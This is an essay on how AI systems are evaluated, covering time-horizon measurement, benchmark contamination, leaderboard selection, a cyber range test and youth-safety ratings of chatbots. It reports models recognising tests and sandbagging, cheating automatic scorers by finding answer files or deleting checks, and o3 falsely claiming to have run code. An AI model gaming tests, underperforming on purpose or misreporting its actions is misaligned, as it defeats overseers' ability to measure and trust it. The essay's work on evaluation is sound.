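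In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) ask developers for two promises. Under a legal safe harbour, a developer would not sue people who test its systems in good faith and follow rules on reporting what they find. Under a technical safe harbour, it would not close their accounts for this testing. The technical safe harbour matters more from day to day, because researchers are far more likely to be banned automatically than sued.

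It is hard to tell genuine researchers from people who claim to be doing research to get dangerous information. If developers decide who qualifies, they can favour friendly researchers, and independent research again depends on their permission. Longpre and colleagues suggest that a university or another trusted body could vet applicants instead, or that developers could at least give banned researchers reasons and a proper appeal. A measurement institution could do this vetting for smaller groups, provided it did not also compete with them for access.

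## Measuring what an AI system can do

Even with good access to a system, an evaluator must specify the ability it is measuring, choose tasks, measure how well people do them, keep the answers from the developer, give the system a fair chance, score it, estimate the uncertainty and report the result. A mistake at any step can produce a precise number that doesn't mean what readers think it does.

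METR's time horizon is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. It is a good example to follow through the steps because METR has published so much about the measure's weaknesses.

### Stating the ability and choosing tasks

A claim about an AI system's ability should be specific enough that a failure would count against it, such as "can fix a reported fault in an unfamiliar program without help" rather than "good at programming". In the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, government institutes from nine countries and the European Union recommend that evaluators define the ability before testing, say what the definition leaves out, and measure the ability's components separately. A mathematics test written as long English stories,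 for example, also tests reading.

METR's tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained and has a result that a computer can check. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that most jobs are messier. A two-hour task is closer to what a new hire could do in two hours than to what someone who already knows the project could. Models usually finish tasks several times faster than people, so the time horizon isn't the time a model spends working.

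A developer can draw realistic tasks from its customers' requests, while an outsider mostly has to guess what those requests look like. But an outsider can choose to measure an ability the developer would prefer nobody measured, and has less reason to report only the benchmarks on which the system did well.

### The human baseline

A score of 60% could be impressive or poor, depending on how people do on the same tasks. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to attempt its tasks, usually with the same instructions and tools as the AI. It then takes the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. For three people who took one, two and four hours, that is the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4, or two hours. One very slow person has less influence on this figure than on an ordinary average.

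METR often lacks good measurements of how long its tasks take people. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that 29% of the 228 tasks rely on an expert's estimate instead. Measured times are scarcest for long tasks, which matter most for assessing the best models. When METR enlarged its task collection in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more (METR, 2026).

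In a March note on its statistical methods, METR (2026) estimated that 80% of the expert guesses fall within a factor of four of the true length, so a task listed at 12 hours might take three. The tasks listed as longest are disproportionately those whose length experts overestimated, so the errors don't cancel out among them and probably inflate the horizons of the strongest models.

Ignoring failed human attempts has the opposite effect. If two people finish a task in three hours and two others give up after six, a three-hour estimate understates its difficulty. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that taking failures into account raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

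Better human baselines are expensive. Paying four professionals $100 an hour to each spend 40 hours on a task would cost $16,000, or $480,000 for 30 such tasks. A developer can afford that and has plenty of engineers to do the tasks. An independent body would struggle to pay, but it can recruit people with no stake in the result and publish their times.

### Held-out tests and FrontierMath

If a test's questions and answers were in a model's training data, the test may measure the model's memory rather than its ability. A developer can keep a test away from its training team, but outsiders have to take its word for that. An independent evaluator can write a held-out test and keep the answers itself. The questions still reach the developer's computers whenever the model runs there, so the evaluator also needs the developer to promise not to store them.

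About 15% of METR's tasks are public and the rest are private. When METR left out the public ones, most models' time horizons changed by 5% to 10%, but that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. METR concluded that the scores were probably legitimate and that a handful of tasks had too much influence, although the drop looks like contamination. Anthropic said it had not trained on the tasks, and METR noticed that the model also did well on similar optimisation problems elsewhere. METR's conclusion is plausible, but part of the evidence is Anthropic's own statement.

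FrontierMath shows how an independent benchmark can lose some of its independence before anyone uses it. Epoch AI announced this collection of original, very hard mathematics problems in November 2024. On December 20, OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had solved about 25% of them, while earlier models had solved less than 2%. At about the same time, Epoch disclosed in a new version of its paper that OpenAI had supported the benchmark.

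In January 2025, a user of the forum LessWrong complained about how little Epoch had told the contributing mathematicians. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, confirmed that Epoch's contract had prevented it from disclosing its partnership with OpenAI until around the launch of o3. OpenAI had access to a large share of the problems and solutions, and had agreed only verbally not to train on them. Epoch later said that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them.

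Nobody has shown that OpenAI trained on the problems. But a developer can benefit from a test without training on it, for example by trying several versions of a model and keeping the one that scores best. Epoch apologised, promised to tell future contributors about funding and access, and set aside about 50 problems whose solutions it would not give OpenAI. Withholding the solutions was only a partial remedy, because OpenAI would still receive the questions.

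Epoch then ran the test itself and found in April 2025 that the released version of o3 solved about 10% of the problems. OpenAI's figure of 25% could still have been correct, since the company had probably used more computing power. Epoch also pointed to differences in the setup and the set of problems, and the released model differed from the one OpenAI had tested in December. But customers could only buy the released model, and they could learn little about it from OpenAI's figure.

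### Giving the system a fair chance

A model can fail a task because of a confusing prompt, a time limit or a missing tool. Evaluators call removing such obstacles elicitation. METR first tries a new model on a small development set of tasks. At this stage it chooses the scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and feeds it the results of its actions, and fixes failures unrelated to the model's ability. It then runs the model on the larger test set, with six attempts at each task.

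Keeping the two sets apart matters because an evaluator who adjusts prompts until the score improves is partly fitting the prompts to those questions. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. As a starting point, it suggests looking closely at two to five questions, tuning on roughly 70% to 80% of the rest, and keeping 20% to 30% for the final score. Using fewer questions for the final score makes it less precise. A 200-question test would leave perhaps 50 questions for the final score, and if a model got half of them right, its score would have a standard error of 7 percentage points.

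A developer has an advantage in measuring its own model because it knows which prompts suit the model, can run it for as long as it likes and can train it further. An outsider with a week and a small budget may well underestimate the model. However, a developer that spends a month tuning its own model and an afternoon on a rival's will produce an unfair comparison. An independent body can put the same effort into both models.

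A model may also recognise that it is being tested, and then behave better or deliberately perform worse than it would in real use. Some models' written reasoning mentions the test, and an evaluator can count and report these mentions. Their absence is weak evidence, because a model might recognise a test without mentioning it. Outsiders can make tasks more realistic, and developers can also intervene inside the model. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reports that the model misbehaved somewhat more often in some settings when the company suppressed the internal patterns associated with recognising a test. An outsider would need access to the model's internals to repeat this experiment.

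### Scoring

Automatic scoring is cheap and consistent, but a model can exploit it, for example by finding an answer file left on the test computer or deleting the check it was supposed to pass. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR's May risk report found that at least 16% of apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours were illegitimate. If a model appeared to pass 50 of 100 such runs, removing 16% of the passes would leave 42.

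METR uses language models and keyword searches to look for cheating in its runs, and several people review whatever the search finds. When a language model grades open-ended answers, the international network wants evaluators to compare its grades with human grades on a representative sample. The network also warns that automatic scoring can lead evaluators to choose abilities that are easy to score automatically. METR has found that models do worse when people judge their work as a whole than when automatic checks score it.

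Developers can search far more transcripts for cheating than outsiders can, including the model's full reasoning. But they have a reason to fix a scorer that wrongly fails their model before one that wrongly passes it. Outsiders have less reason to treat the two errors differently.

### How METR fits the time horizon

METR fits a curve for each model that predicts its chance of success from the length of a task:

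p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely. It gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar tasks, so that 20 variations on one problem don't dominate.

When t equals h, the formula gives a 50% chance of success. Suppose h is 12 hours and β is two thirds. On a task of 1.5 hours, one eighth of the horizon, the odds of success are 8^(2/3), or 4 to 1, which is a probability of 80%. These figures are close to METR's central estimates for the best public models in early 2026, a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 1.5 hours. The 80% horizon is more relevant to an employer who needs a job done reliably.

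OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded about half the time on tasks around its two-hour horizon, but its chances varied from task to task. It always passed about a third of these tasks, always failed about a third and had mixed results on the rest.

The fitted horizon depends heavily on the analysis. In one check, METR counted every attempt by Claude Opus 4.6 at tasks under 15 minutes as a success. This improved the model's record but cut its horizon from 12 hours to 9. With no failures on easy tasks to accommodate, the curve could be steeper, so it crossed 50% sooner. Most of the other changes METR tried also lowered the horizons of recent models:

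| Change | Effect on recent models' 50% horizons |
|---|---|
| Correct a mistake in the fitting, as METR did in March 2026 | Down by up to 20% |
| Use another reasonable curve | Down by up to 35% |
| Count no task as longer than 8 hours | Down by 10–15% |
| Allow for errors in human times | Down by perhaps 30%, but anything from 0 to 60% is possible |
| Draw a different sample of tasks | Often a factor of 2 either way |

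Nguyen and Fithian found a further problem with the shape of METR's curve, which assumes that every tenfold increase in task length is an equal step in difficulty. In the data, tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Moving from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Their model, which allows for this flat stretch, predicts success better, but they don't dispute the exponential growth.

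The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons. ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a plausible systematic error in human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. If every task takes half as long as METR thinks, every horizon is twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time stays the same. An error that grows with task length would change the doubling time. Such an error could arise if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, which ErnestScribbler could not check without more data.

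METR said its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had at the time. When a model passes nearly every task, there are too few failures to estimate the task length at which its success rate would fall to 50%. The early 2026 estimate of 12 hours already had a range of 5 to 61 hours.

METR has since added longer tasks, in an update of November 20. Citing The Information, Faisal reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Models still fell short of people on work that calls for judgement. METR's update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds in its title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

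A developer could reduce the error due to chance by running a test thousands of times, but it would find it harder to publish a range as wide as 5 to 61 hours alongside a product launch. METR can publish such a range, and when it found a mistake in its own fitting, it corrected the published results for models from several companies.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Most benchmarks are useful for only a year or two, so comparing a 2023 model with a 2026 model usually means comparing results on different tests. Epoch's index links the tests through models evaluated on both. If model A beats model B on an old test, and B beats model C on a new one, the index can rank A above C even though they were never evaluated on the same test.

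Ho, Denain and colleagues set out the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). It treats each model as having one overall capability, C, and each benchmark as having a difficulty, D, and a slope, a. The predicted score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A computer adjusts all the values together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch fixes two points on the scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. *The Epoch Brief* of November 11, 2026 put Claude Fable 5.2 at a record 174, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 169. That five-point lead is a quarter of the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, but it doesn't mean that Fable 5.2 is 3% more capable than Astra.

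A person who has never heard of METR can understand a time horizon of 12 hours, but a score of 174 means nothing without other scores to compare it with. Nguyen and Fithian describe this as a drawback of combining many benchmarks.

Under this formula, the index also becomes unreliable when its tests get too easy. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1, a model that scores 50% has an estimated capability of 150, and an error of 2 percentage points either way moves that estimate by less than one point. For a model that scores 95%, the same error means the estimate could be anywhere from 176 to 185. A few errors in the answer key could therefore affect the results more than a real difference between the two best models.

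The index is least certain for a new model with only a few scores. It also reduces a model to one number, so a system that is excellent at mathematics and mediocre at everything else can get the same score as one that is good at most things. The choice of benchmarks determines which of the two the index favours. Developers know which benchmarks the index uses, and if a company tunes its models to them, the models' index scores will rise faster than their abilities.

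An independent body is still best suited to run such an index, because it can set the same conditions for every company's models and no developer would accept a rival's choice of benchmarks. A developer can add scores for its unreleased models.

### The best of 27

Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors ask two anonymous chatbots a question and vote for the better answer. Its operators turn the votes into ratings similar to chess ratings. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that a few large developers could test many private variants of a model there and publish a rating only for the one they chose to release. Meta tested 27 private variants in the months before it released Llama 4.

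Suppose all 27 variants are equally good, with a true rating of 1,400. Each measured rating is a little too high or too low by chance, with a standard error of 8 points. A developer that picks one variant in advance will on average see 1,400. A developer that picks the highest of the 27 will on average see about 1,416, because it has also picked the luckiest. For errors that follow the normal curve, the average of the largest of n is

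E(max) = ∫ x · n · φ(x) · Φ(x)^(n−1) dx

where φ is the height of the curve at x and Φ is the share of the curve below x. For n = 27 this comes to about 2.0 standard errors. Any one variant has only a 2.3% chance of landing more than two standard errors too high, but with 27 variants there is a 46% chance that at least one will.

Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of a model. The copies received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, and several other models ranked between them.

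The operators replied that a published policy let every developer test before release, and that they list only models that the public can use. New votes after release correct a score that started high by luck. The operators also objected that choosing the best of several variants is a normal way to build a better product. Real variants differ in quality, so some of the winner's lead will usually be genuine.

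Fresh votes reduce the error in the winner's rating. If its first 3,000 votes overstate the rating by 16 points and 9,000 unbiased votes follow, the combined rating is only about 4 points too high. But launch announcements use the early rating. Developers also learn what voters like from private testing, and fresh votes can't correct for that because the new voters like the same things.

Meta reached second place on the leaderboard with an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick tuned for conversation, but the downloadable version later placed 32nd. The leaderboard's operators said Meta had not followed their policy as they intended, and they tightened the policy. An independent leaderboard could go further by listing the number of private variants beside each rating and counting only votes cast after release.

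### Reporting the cyber range results

On December 1, 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models had beaten its hardest cyber range, a simulated company network for testing attacks. The institute spent five months building the range, called Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. Unlike the institute's earlier ranges, it had no deliberately planted way in.

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 attempts that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours and $168 of model use, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and repaired their own tools, behaviour the institute had not seen on its cyber ranges before.

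The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) states near the top that the models' cyber safeguards were off, so the results don't describe the public product. It also reports that the network had no defenders, so a noisy attack that a real security team would have noticed and stopped could count as a success.

The third fact, and the most awkward for the institute, is that a mistake in setting up the range gave the models more access at the start than it had intended. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) calls this a head start. The head start doesn't fully explain the result, since the models still had to find a route that nobody had planned. But only a rerun with the mistake corrected could show how often they would succeed from the intended starting point.

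Twelve successes in 12 attempts also leave some statistical uncertainty. A model with a true success rate of 78% would have about a 5% chance of such a run, so the results are strong evidence that the rate on this network is at least that high. They are much weaker evidence about other networks, because 12 attacks on one network count as a single test item. It also matters what happened to any GPT-6 Astra runs that didn't finish, since dropping runs that were going badly would raise the success rate.

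OpenAI, which developed GPT-6.2 Astra, could have written an equally candid report, and it would have known more about how the model was trained. But it had already given the model its highest cyber risk rating, so it would have had to admit a flaw in a result that supported that rating. The institute had less to lose by admitting the flaw, and the disclosure gives readers some reason to believe the rest of the report.

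For routine tests, the international network wants evaluators to keep full logs and record the model version, the company running it, the settings and the exact test code. Publishing everything would ruin a held-out test and could help attackers. Canada's institute therefore recommends disclosing aims and methods but withholding dangerous material and test data, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

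### Why tests wear out

The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said he had expected Zero Energy to last much longer. A test is saturated when the best systems score so highly that their results no longer show which is better. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, 99.9% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws.

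Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, describe this decline with a simple formula. How well a question separates the best models is

d = φ(θ − c) × (1 − z)

where θ is the question's difficulty, c is the ability of the best models, and z, between 0 and 1, is how far developers or their models already know what to expect. The function φ is highest when difficulty and ability match. As models improve, easy questions stop being informative, and leaks or deliberate preparation can spoil the hard ones too. Replacing them gets more expensive, because fewer and fewer people can write a question at the edge of what the models can do. Esposito and Zhang's evidence on those people's pay comes from micro1, a platform that supplies such experts and so has an interest in the idea that they are scarce.

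Benchmarks would saturate even if developers never looked at the tests. A separate argument, which goes back to the economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 work on monetary policy, is that a measure stops being a good guide once people aim at it. A benchmark score reflects both general ability and skills that are useful only on that benchmark. These tend to improve together until people aim at the score, after which a developer will work on whichever is easier to improve.

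According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model that scored 100% on the public version of ExploitBench scored 39% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. The older flaws may have been in its training data, or the new ones may have been harder. Giving both versions to security experts who had seen neither would help distinguish these explanations.

Training for a test does the least damage when the test is nearly the same as what people care about. A developer that trains its model to break into one well-defended network after another may beat Zero Energy, but the model will also be able to break into well-defended networks. A model can much more easily master multiple-choice questions about hacking without learning to hack.

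An independent body can watch for this decay by running a public test beside a private one of equal difficulty. If a model scores 90% on the public test and 88% on the private one, the public score is probably still sound. If the gap grows to 20 points, the body should retire the public test. Esposito and Zhang likewise favour secret questions with open procedures. The body will have to keep paying for new questions, which is hard to do on a grant that covers building a benchmark once.

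### Attempts at a common method

The international network completed its guidance in 2026, in time for a meeting in Seoul. The guidance is most useful to a new evaluator running existing question-and-answer tests. It doesn't cover how to build a test or interpret the results, nor does it cover tests of safeguards, how models tend to behave, or how much they help a person do something harmful. It also excludes tests of AI agents, such as the time horizon and Zero Energy, although much of the advice applies to them. The network plans to cover agents next.

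The network also does not settle which steps an evaluator with little money should skip. France's institute suggests starting with the decision the work will inform, asking which results would change that decision, and running a light test before paying for a thorough one.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, has tried to make results comparable for people who don't follow benchmarks. Its AI Capability Indicators, published in June 2025, rate AI on nine scales: language, social interaction, problem solving, creativity, critical thinking, knowledge and memory, vision, handling objects, and robotic intelligence. Each scale runs from level 1, for problems that computers solved long ago, to level 5, for the full range of human ability. Experts reviewed the available tests and put AI at level 3 for language and level 2 for problem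 solving.

An education minister can use a scale like this to compare AI with what schools teach, which is hard to do with an Epoch score of 174. But its five levels are too coarse to show a year's progress, and the experts had to rely on judgement where good tests didn't exist, especially for social and physical skills. The first ratings also describe the systems of late 2024, when the best models could solve at most about a quarter of FrontierMath.

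## Measuring harm to users

A test of a chatbot's answers measures what the chatbot writes. Whether anyone gets hurt also depends on how many people have conversations in which a bad answer matters, and on what they do afterwards. The expected number of injuries in a year is

injuries = N × k × f × h

Here N is the number of users, k is the number of risky conversations each user has in a year, f is the share of those conversations in which the chatbot responds badly, and h is the chance that a bad response injures someone who would otherwise have been unharmed. A laboratory that sends prompts to a chatbot estimates only f.

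Suppose a chatbot has 10 million teenage users who each have two risky conversations a year, or 20 million in all. A laboratory tries 300 prompts and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is f, the chance of 300 clean results is (1 − f)^300, which is about 5% when f is 1%. More generally, the statistical rule of three says that after n trials without a failure, the rate could plausibly be as high as 3/n. The chatbot's failure rate could therefore plausibly be as high as 1%, which would mean 200,000 bad responses a year.

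If one bad response in 1,000 leads to an injury, 200 teenagers would be injured, compared with two if the rate is one in 100,000. There is no good estimate of this rate, h, for any chatbot, so a perfect score on 300 prompts is compatible with either number of injuries.

The laboratory would need 30,000 clean results to bring the ceiling down to 2,000 bad responses. Running 30 prompts 1,000 times each wouldn't satisfy the rule, which assumes independent trials drawn from teenagers' real conversations. These can last for hours. In an earlier assessment of chatbots as mental health support, Common Sense Media told companies to fix safeguards that weakened in long conversations, a fault that testing with single prompts would not reveal.

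### Counting the people exposed

Developers hold most of the data on N and k. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week about 0.15% of active users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI said in September 2026 that ChatGPT had over 1 billion weekly users. If the share has stayed the same, about 1.5 million people have such conversations each week.

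OpenAI warns that such estimates may change materially, because rare conversations are hard to count. Suppose 15 in every 10,000 users are in danger, and a detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It will flag about 14 people who are in danger and 100 who aren't. Counting the flags would overstate the number of users in danger more than sevenfold.

The same post reports that GPT-5 responded as intended in 91% of more than 1,000 difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm. The remaining 9% shouldn't be applied to the 1.5 million, because OpenAI chose conversations that were likely to go wrong. For real traffic, OpenAI published an estimated 65% fall in the rate of bad responses but not the rate itself, so outsiders can't work out how many remain. Whether a response is bad is also partly a matter of opinion, since clinicians who rated the same responses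 agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

Outsiders can measure some of the exposure by surveying people. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* reports on a nationally representative survey of 1,211 Americans aged 9 to 17. Nearly half of those aged 9 to 12 had used a chatbot or companion, although the most popular chatbots set a minimum age of 13. A developer's records would probably not identify many of these children, because they have to claim to be older to get an account.

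*OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (Geo News, 2026) reports figures that OpenAI released in October, which show that fewer than 2% of teenagers use ChatGPT for more than three hours at a stretch. Even a small percentage can represent many people, since 2% of 10 million is 200,000. The figures may also leave out teenagers whom OpenAI takes for adults. *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026), written by a member of the Youth AI Safety Institute's staff, describes a week in which testers sent roughly 1,000 prompts from adult accounts, with plenty of hints that they were children. ChatGPT never moved them to its teen mode, even after they wrote that they were 13.

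### How car crash ratings work

The Youth AI Safety Institute takes independent car crash tests as its model, according to the launch announcement by its parent organisation, Common Sense Media (2026). The best-known American crash tester outside government is the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurance associations founded in 1959 and car insurers still fund. Insurers pay claims when people get hurt, so they generally gain from safer cars, whichever company makes them.

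IIHS normally buys its cars from dealers, so a carmaker can't send it a specially strengthened one. In a test it introduced in 1995, a car travelling at 40 miles an hour hits a barrier with 40% of its front. Sensors in a dummy record the forces on the head, neck, chest and legs, and engineers measure how far the space around the driver collapses. IIHS uses published cut-offs to turn these measurements into a rating of good, acceptable, marginal or poor.

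These ratings predict deaths on real roads. Eric Teoh and Adrian Lund of IIHS found in 2011 that drivers of cars rated good in its side test were 70% less likely to die in a driver-side crash than drivers of cars rated poor, after allowing for differences such as vehicle weight. In an earlier IIHS study of frontal crashes, the difference was 46%. IIHS was checking its own ratings in both studies, but the US government keeps a public record of every fatal crash on the country's roads, so other researchers can repeat the analysis.

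Cars also improved after the ratings began. About one in five vehicles earned a good rating when IIHS started its side test in 2003, and nearly all did by 2020. Federal rules on side impacts got stricter over the same period, so the ratings can't explain all of the improvement.

Some carmakers did just enough to pass IIHS's crash tests. In 2012 IIHS added a harder frontal test on the driver's side. Four years later it ran the same test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs with good driver-side ratings, and only one did well enough to earn a good rating. IIHS soon began rating both sides.

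### The Youth AI Safety Institute

*Unpacking the Goals of Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute* (Hendrix, 2026) gives the institute's annual budget as $20 million. The money comes from wealthy individuals, from foundations such as Hewlett and Walton, and from Anthropic, the OpenAI Foundation and Pinterest. The industry funding is the largest departure from the crash-test model, because IIHS doesn't depend on Ford and Toyota for its running costs. Readers need to know what share of the budget comes from the companies and whether the institute could operate without that money.

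The institute operates under Common Sense Media, and the former US surgeon general Vivek Murthy chairs its board of advisers. Current employees and affiliates of funders or partner organisations can't be advisers, but former employees can. One adviser, John Giannandrea, used to run search and AI at Google, whose AI search features the institute has since rated. Companies see the findings before publication and can point out factual errors, but they can't edit or approve the report.

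Youth AI Safety Institute's *How we conduct AI risk assessments* explains the testing. Researchers pose as teenagers who are curious, vulnerable or provocative, where possible on accounts with the teenage protections switched on. They often repeat a prompt, because a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time. They then rate the product against eight principles and test it for severe harms, currently in five categories:

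- suicide and self-harm
- sexual exploitation of minors
- dangerous substances
- reinforcing beliefs that reflect impaired reality
- disordered eating

A product must currently recognise at least 95% of clear crisis disclosures. Even under this demanding standard, a chatbot that missed 5% of the 20 million conversations in the earlier example would fail teenagers a million times a year. The institute treats a given failure rate as worse in a product that millions of children use.

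It sets each risk level with a table that combines a harm's severity and likelihood. A severe harm is rated "High" if it is unlikely and "Unacceptable" if it is "infrequent" or more likely. A chatbot that seldom fails can therefore get the same rating as one that fails most of the time. This may be the right advice for a parent, but it gives a developer less reason to make a bad product somewhat better, because the rating wouldn't change. The final rating also depends on the researchers' judgement, whereas a carmaker can compare its own crash measurements with IIHS's cut-offs.

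| Product | Rating in 2026 | Date | Is the developer, or its foundation, a listed funder? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | Unacceptable | January | No |
| Claude | Moderate | March | Yes |
| Google Search's AI features | Unacceptable | July | No |
| ChatGPT for Teens | Unacceptable | October | Yes |

Four ratings can't show whether funding affects them. Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation both fund the institute, but Claude got the mildest rating and ChatGPT the harshest. Common Sense Media also published the Grok and Claude ratings before it launched the institute. A more informative test would be for another evaluator to rerun a random sample of the prompts on all four products and for clinicians to grade the answers without knowing which company's chatbot wrote them.

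### Criticism of the institute

When Hendrix asked about industry funding, Bruce Reed, who leads Common Sense Media's AI work, replied that the companies have no say in the tests, the results or what gets published. He also said that the institute "is not going to do advocacy" and would leave campaigning to Common Sense Media, its parent organisation. Five months later, the institute called on OpenAI to stop marketing ChatGPT for Teens. Common Sense Media's own position is also awkward, because it campaigns for state AI laws and in January 2026 joined OpenAI on a proposed youth safety measure. Families who read the October rating have to trust an organisation that had been OpenAI's political ally earlier that year.

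Fowler replies to OpenAI that the testers also saw parental alerts fail well after the several hours that a newly linked account may need. Either side could settle this by publishing when each account was linked and when each worrying message was sent.

The institute tested teenage accounts in July and early August and reran the same prompts after the launch, but this comparison between the old and new versions of ChatGPT has had less attention. Where clinical reviewers thought a crisis resource was warranted, ChatGPT named a hotline in 33% of responses before the launch and 23% after. Referrals to a specific medical or mental health professional fell from 68% to 58%. But ChatGPT also encouraged teenagers to talk to a trusted adult more often than before, so whether the new mode is worse depends partly on which kinds of help are counted.

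The strength of the hotline result depends on how many of the 4,000 prompts fall into this group. With 100 responses in each round, a 10-point drop would have a standard error of about 6 points, so the drop could easily be due to chance. With 400, it would be hard to dismiss as chance. OpenAI may also have changed the underlying model during those weeks for unrelated reasons, and a before-and-after test can't separate the effects of the two changes.

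Chatbots can change every week or month, as KVIA noted when the institute launched, so these ratings will go out of date much faster than a car's. The institute plans to turn its assessments into repeatable automated tests, which would help. But the ratings would still lack the evidence that makes crash ratings convincing, because nobody has yet shown that teenagers come to less harm with a better-rated chatbot, and there is no public record of chatbot injuries to check the ratings against.

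### Incident reports

Incident databases come closest to such a record. A nonprofit runs the AI Incident Database, which collects mainly press reports of harm involving AI, and the OECD has a monitor that scans the news automatically. They are good at revealing kinds of harm that no tester had thought of. According to Fowler, by October 2026 OpenAI faced at least a dozen lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had fed users' delusions or contributed to self-harm or suicide.

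Databases of reported harms can't show how common a harm is, because they don't record how many people use each product. Suppose a database holds ten reports about a chatbot with 1 billion users and five about a chatbot with 10 million. The second has half as many reports but 50 times as many per user. Even that comparison assumes that journalists and lawyers pay equal attention to both chatbots, when they are much more likely to notice a famous one.

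An official count can also be hard to interpret. As passed in 2025, California's SB 243 requires companies that run companion chatbots to report each year, from July 2027, how often they referred users to crisis services. A higher number could mean more users in crisis, better detection or more users overall. The figure would be much more useful alongside the number of active users and an estimate of the crises the company missed.

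Two independent lists can give a rough idea of how many cases are missing. Suppose a news database has 40 cases, a group of hospitals has 30, and 6 appear on both lists. The database includes a fifth of the hospitals' cases. If it also includes about a fifth of all cases, the total is about 200. The estimate will be too low if some cases are more likely to appear on both lists, for example because the injuries were worse.

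### Investigating a single case

A detailed investigation can explain how a failure happened. Transluce treats incident investigations as a separate line of research from its evaluations. In April 2025, it reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 claimed to have taken actions it had not, such as running code on a laptop, and defended these claims when challenged. Transluce suggested several possible causes that a score on a truthfulness benchmark wouldn't have revealed, including that the system discarded the model's reasoning between turns, so the model could not look back at what it had done.

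Transluce could investigate o3 by talking to it. An injury to a user is harder to investigate because the evidence is in the user's conversations and the company's internal records. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI. They alleged that the company's monitoring had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content and that nobody had intervened. OpenAI denied responsibility and said that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. These accounts could both be accurate, in which case the failure lay largely in what happened after the system flagged the messages, and a test of the chatbot's answers would not examine that.

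One case cannot show what would have happened without the chatbot, or how many other users are in the same position. The families who sue are also a small, unusual group. An outside investigator could do better by picking 50 flagged accounts at random, with privacy protections, and tracing what the company did about each.

### Randomised experiments

Only a comparison group can show whether chatbots cause a harm that also happens without them, such as loneliness. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, each combining a format (text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice) with a type of conversation (personal topics, impersonal topics or anything the person liked).

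On average, participants were slightly less lonely at the end of the four weeks but spent less time with other people. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that the holidays or the season could explain both changes, since every group used a chatbot. The trial could compare different ways of using ChatGPT, but it couldn't test whether using ChatGPT makes people lonelier.

Heavier users ended up lonelier and more dependent on the chatbot, even after adjusting for how lonely and dependent they were at the start. This result drew the most worry, but participants chose how long to talk, so heavier use may not have been the cause. A breakup in the second week, for example, might have made someone lonelier and also led them to use ChatGPT more.

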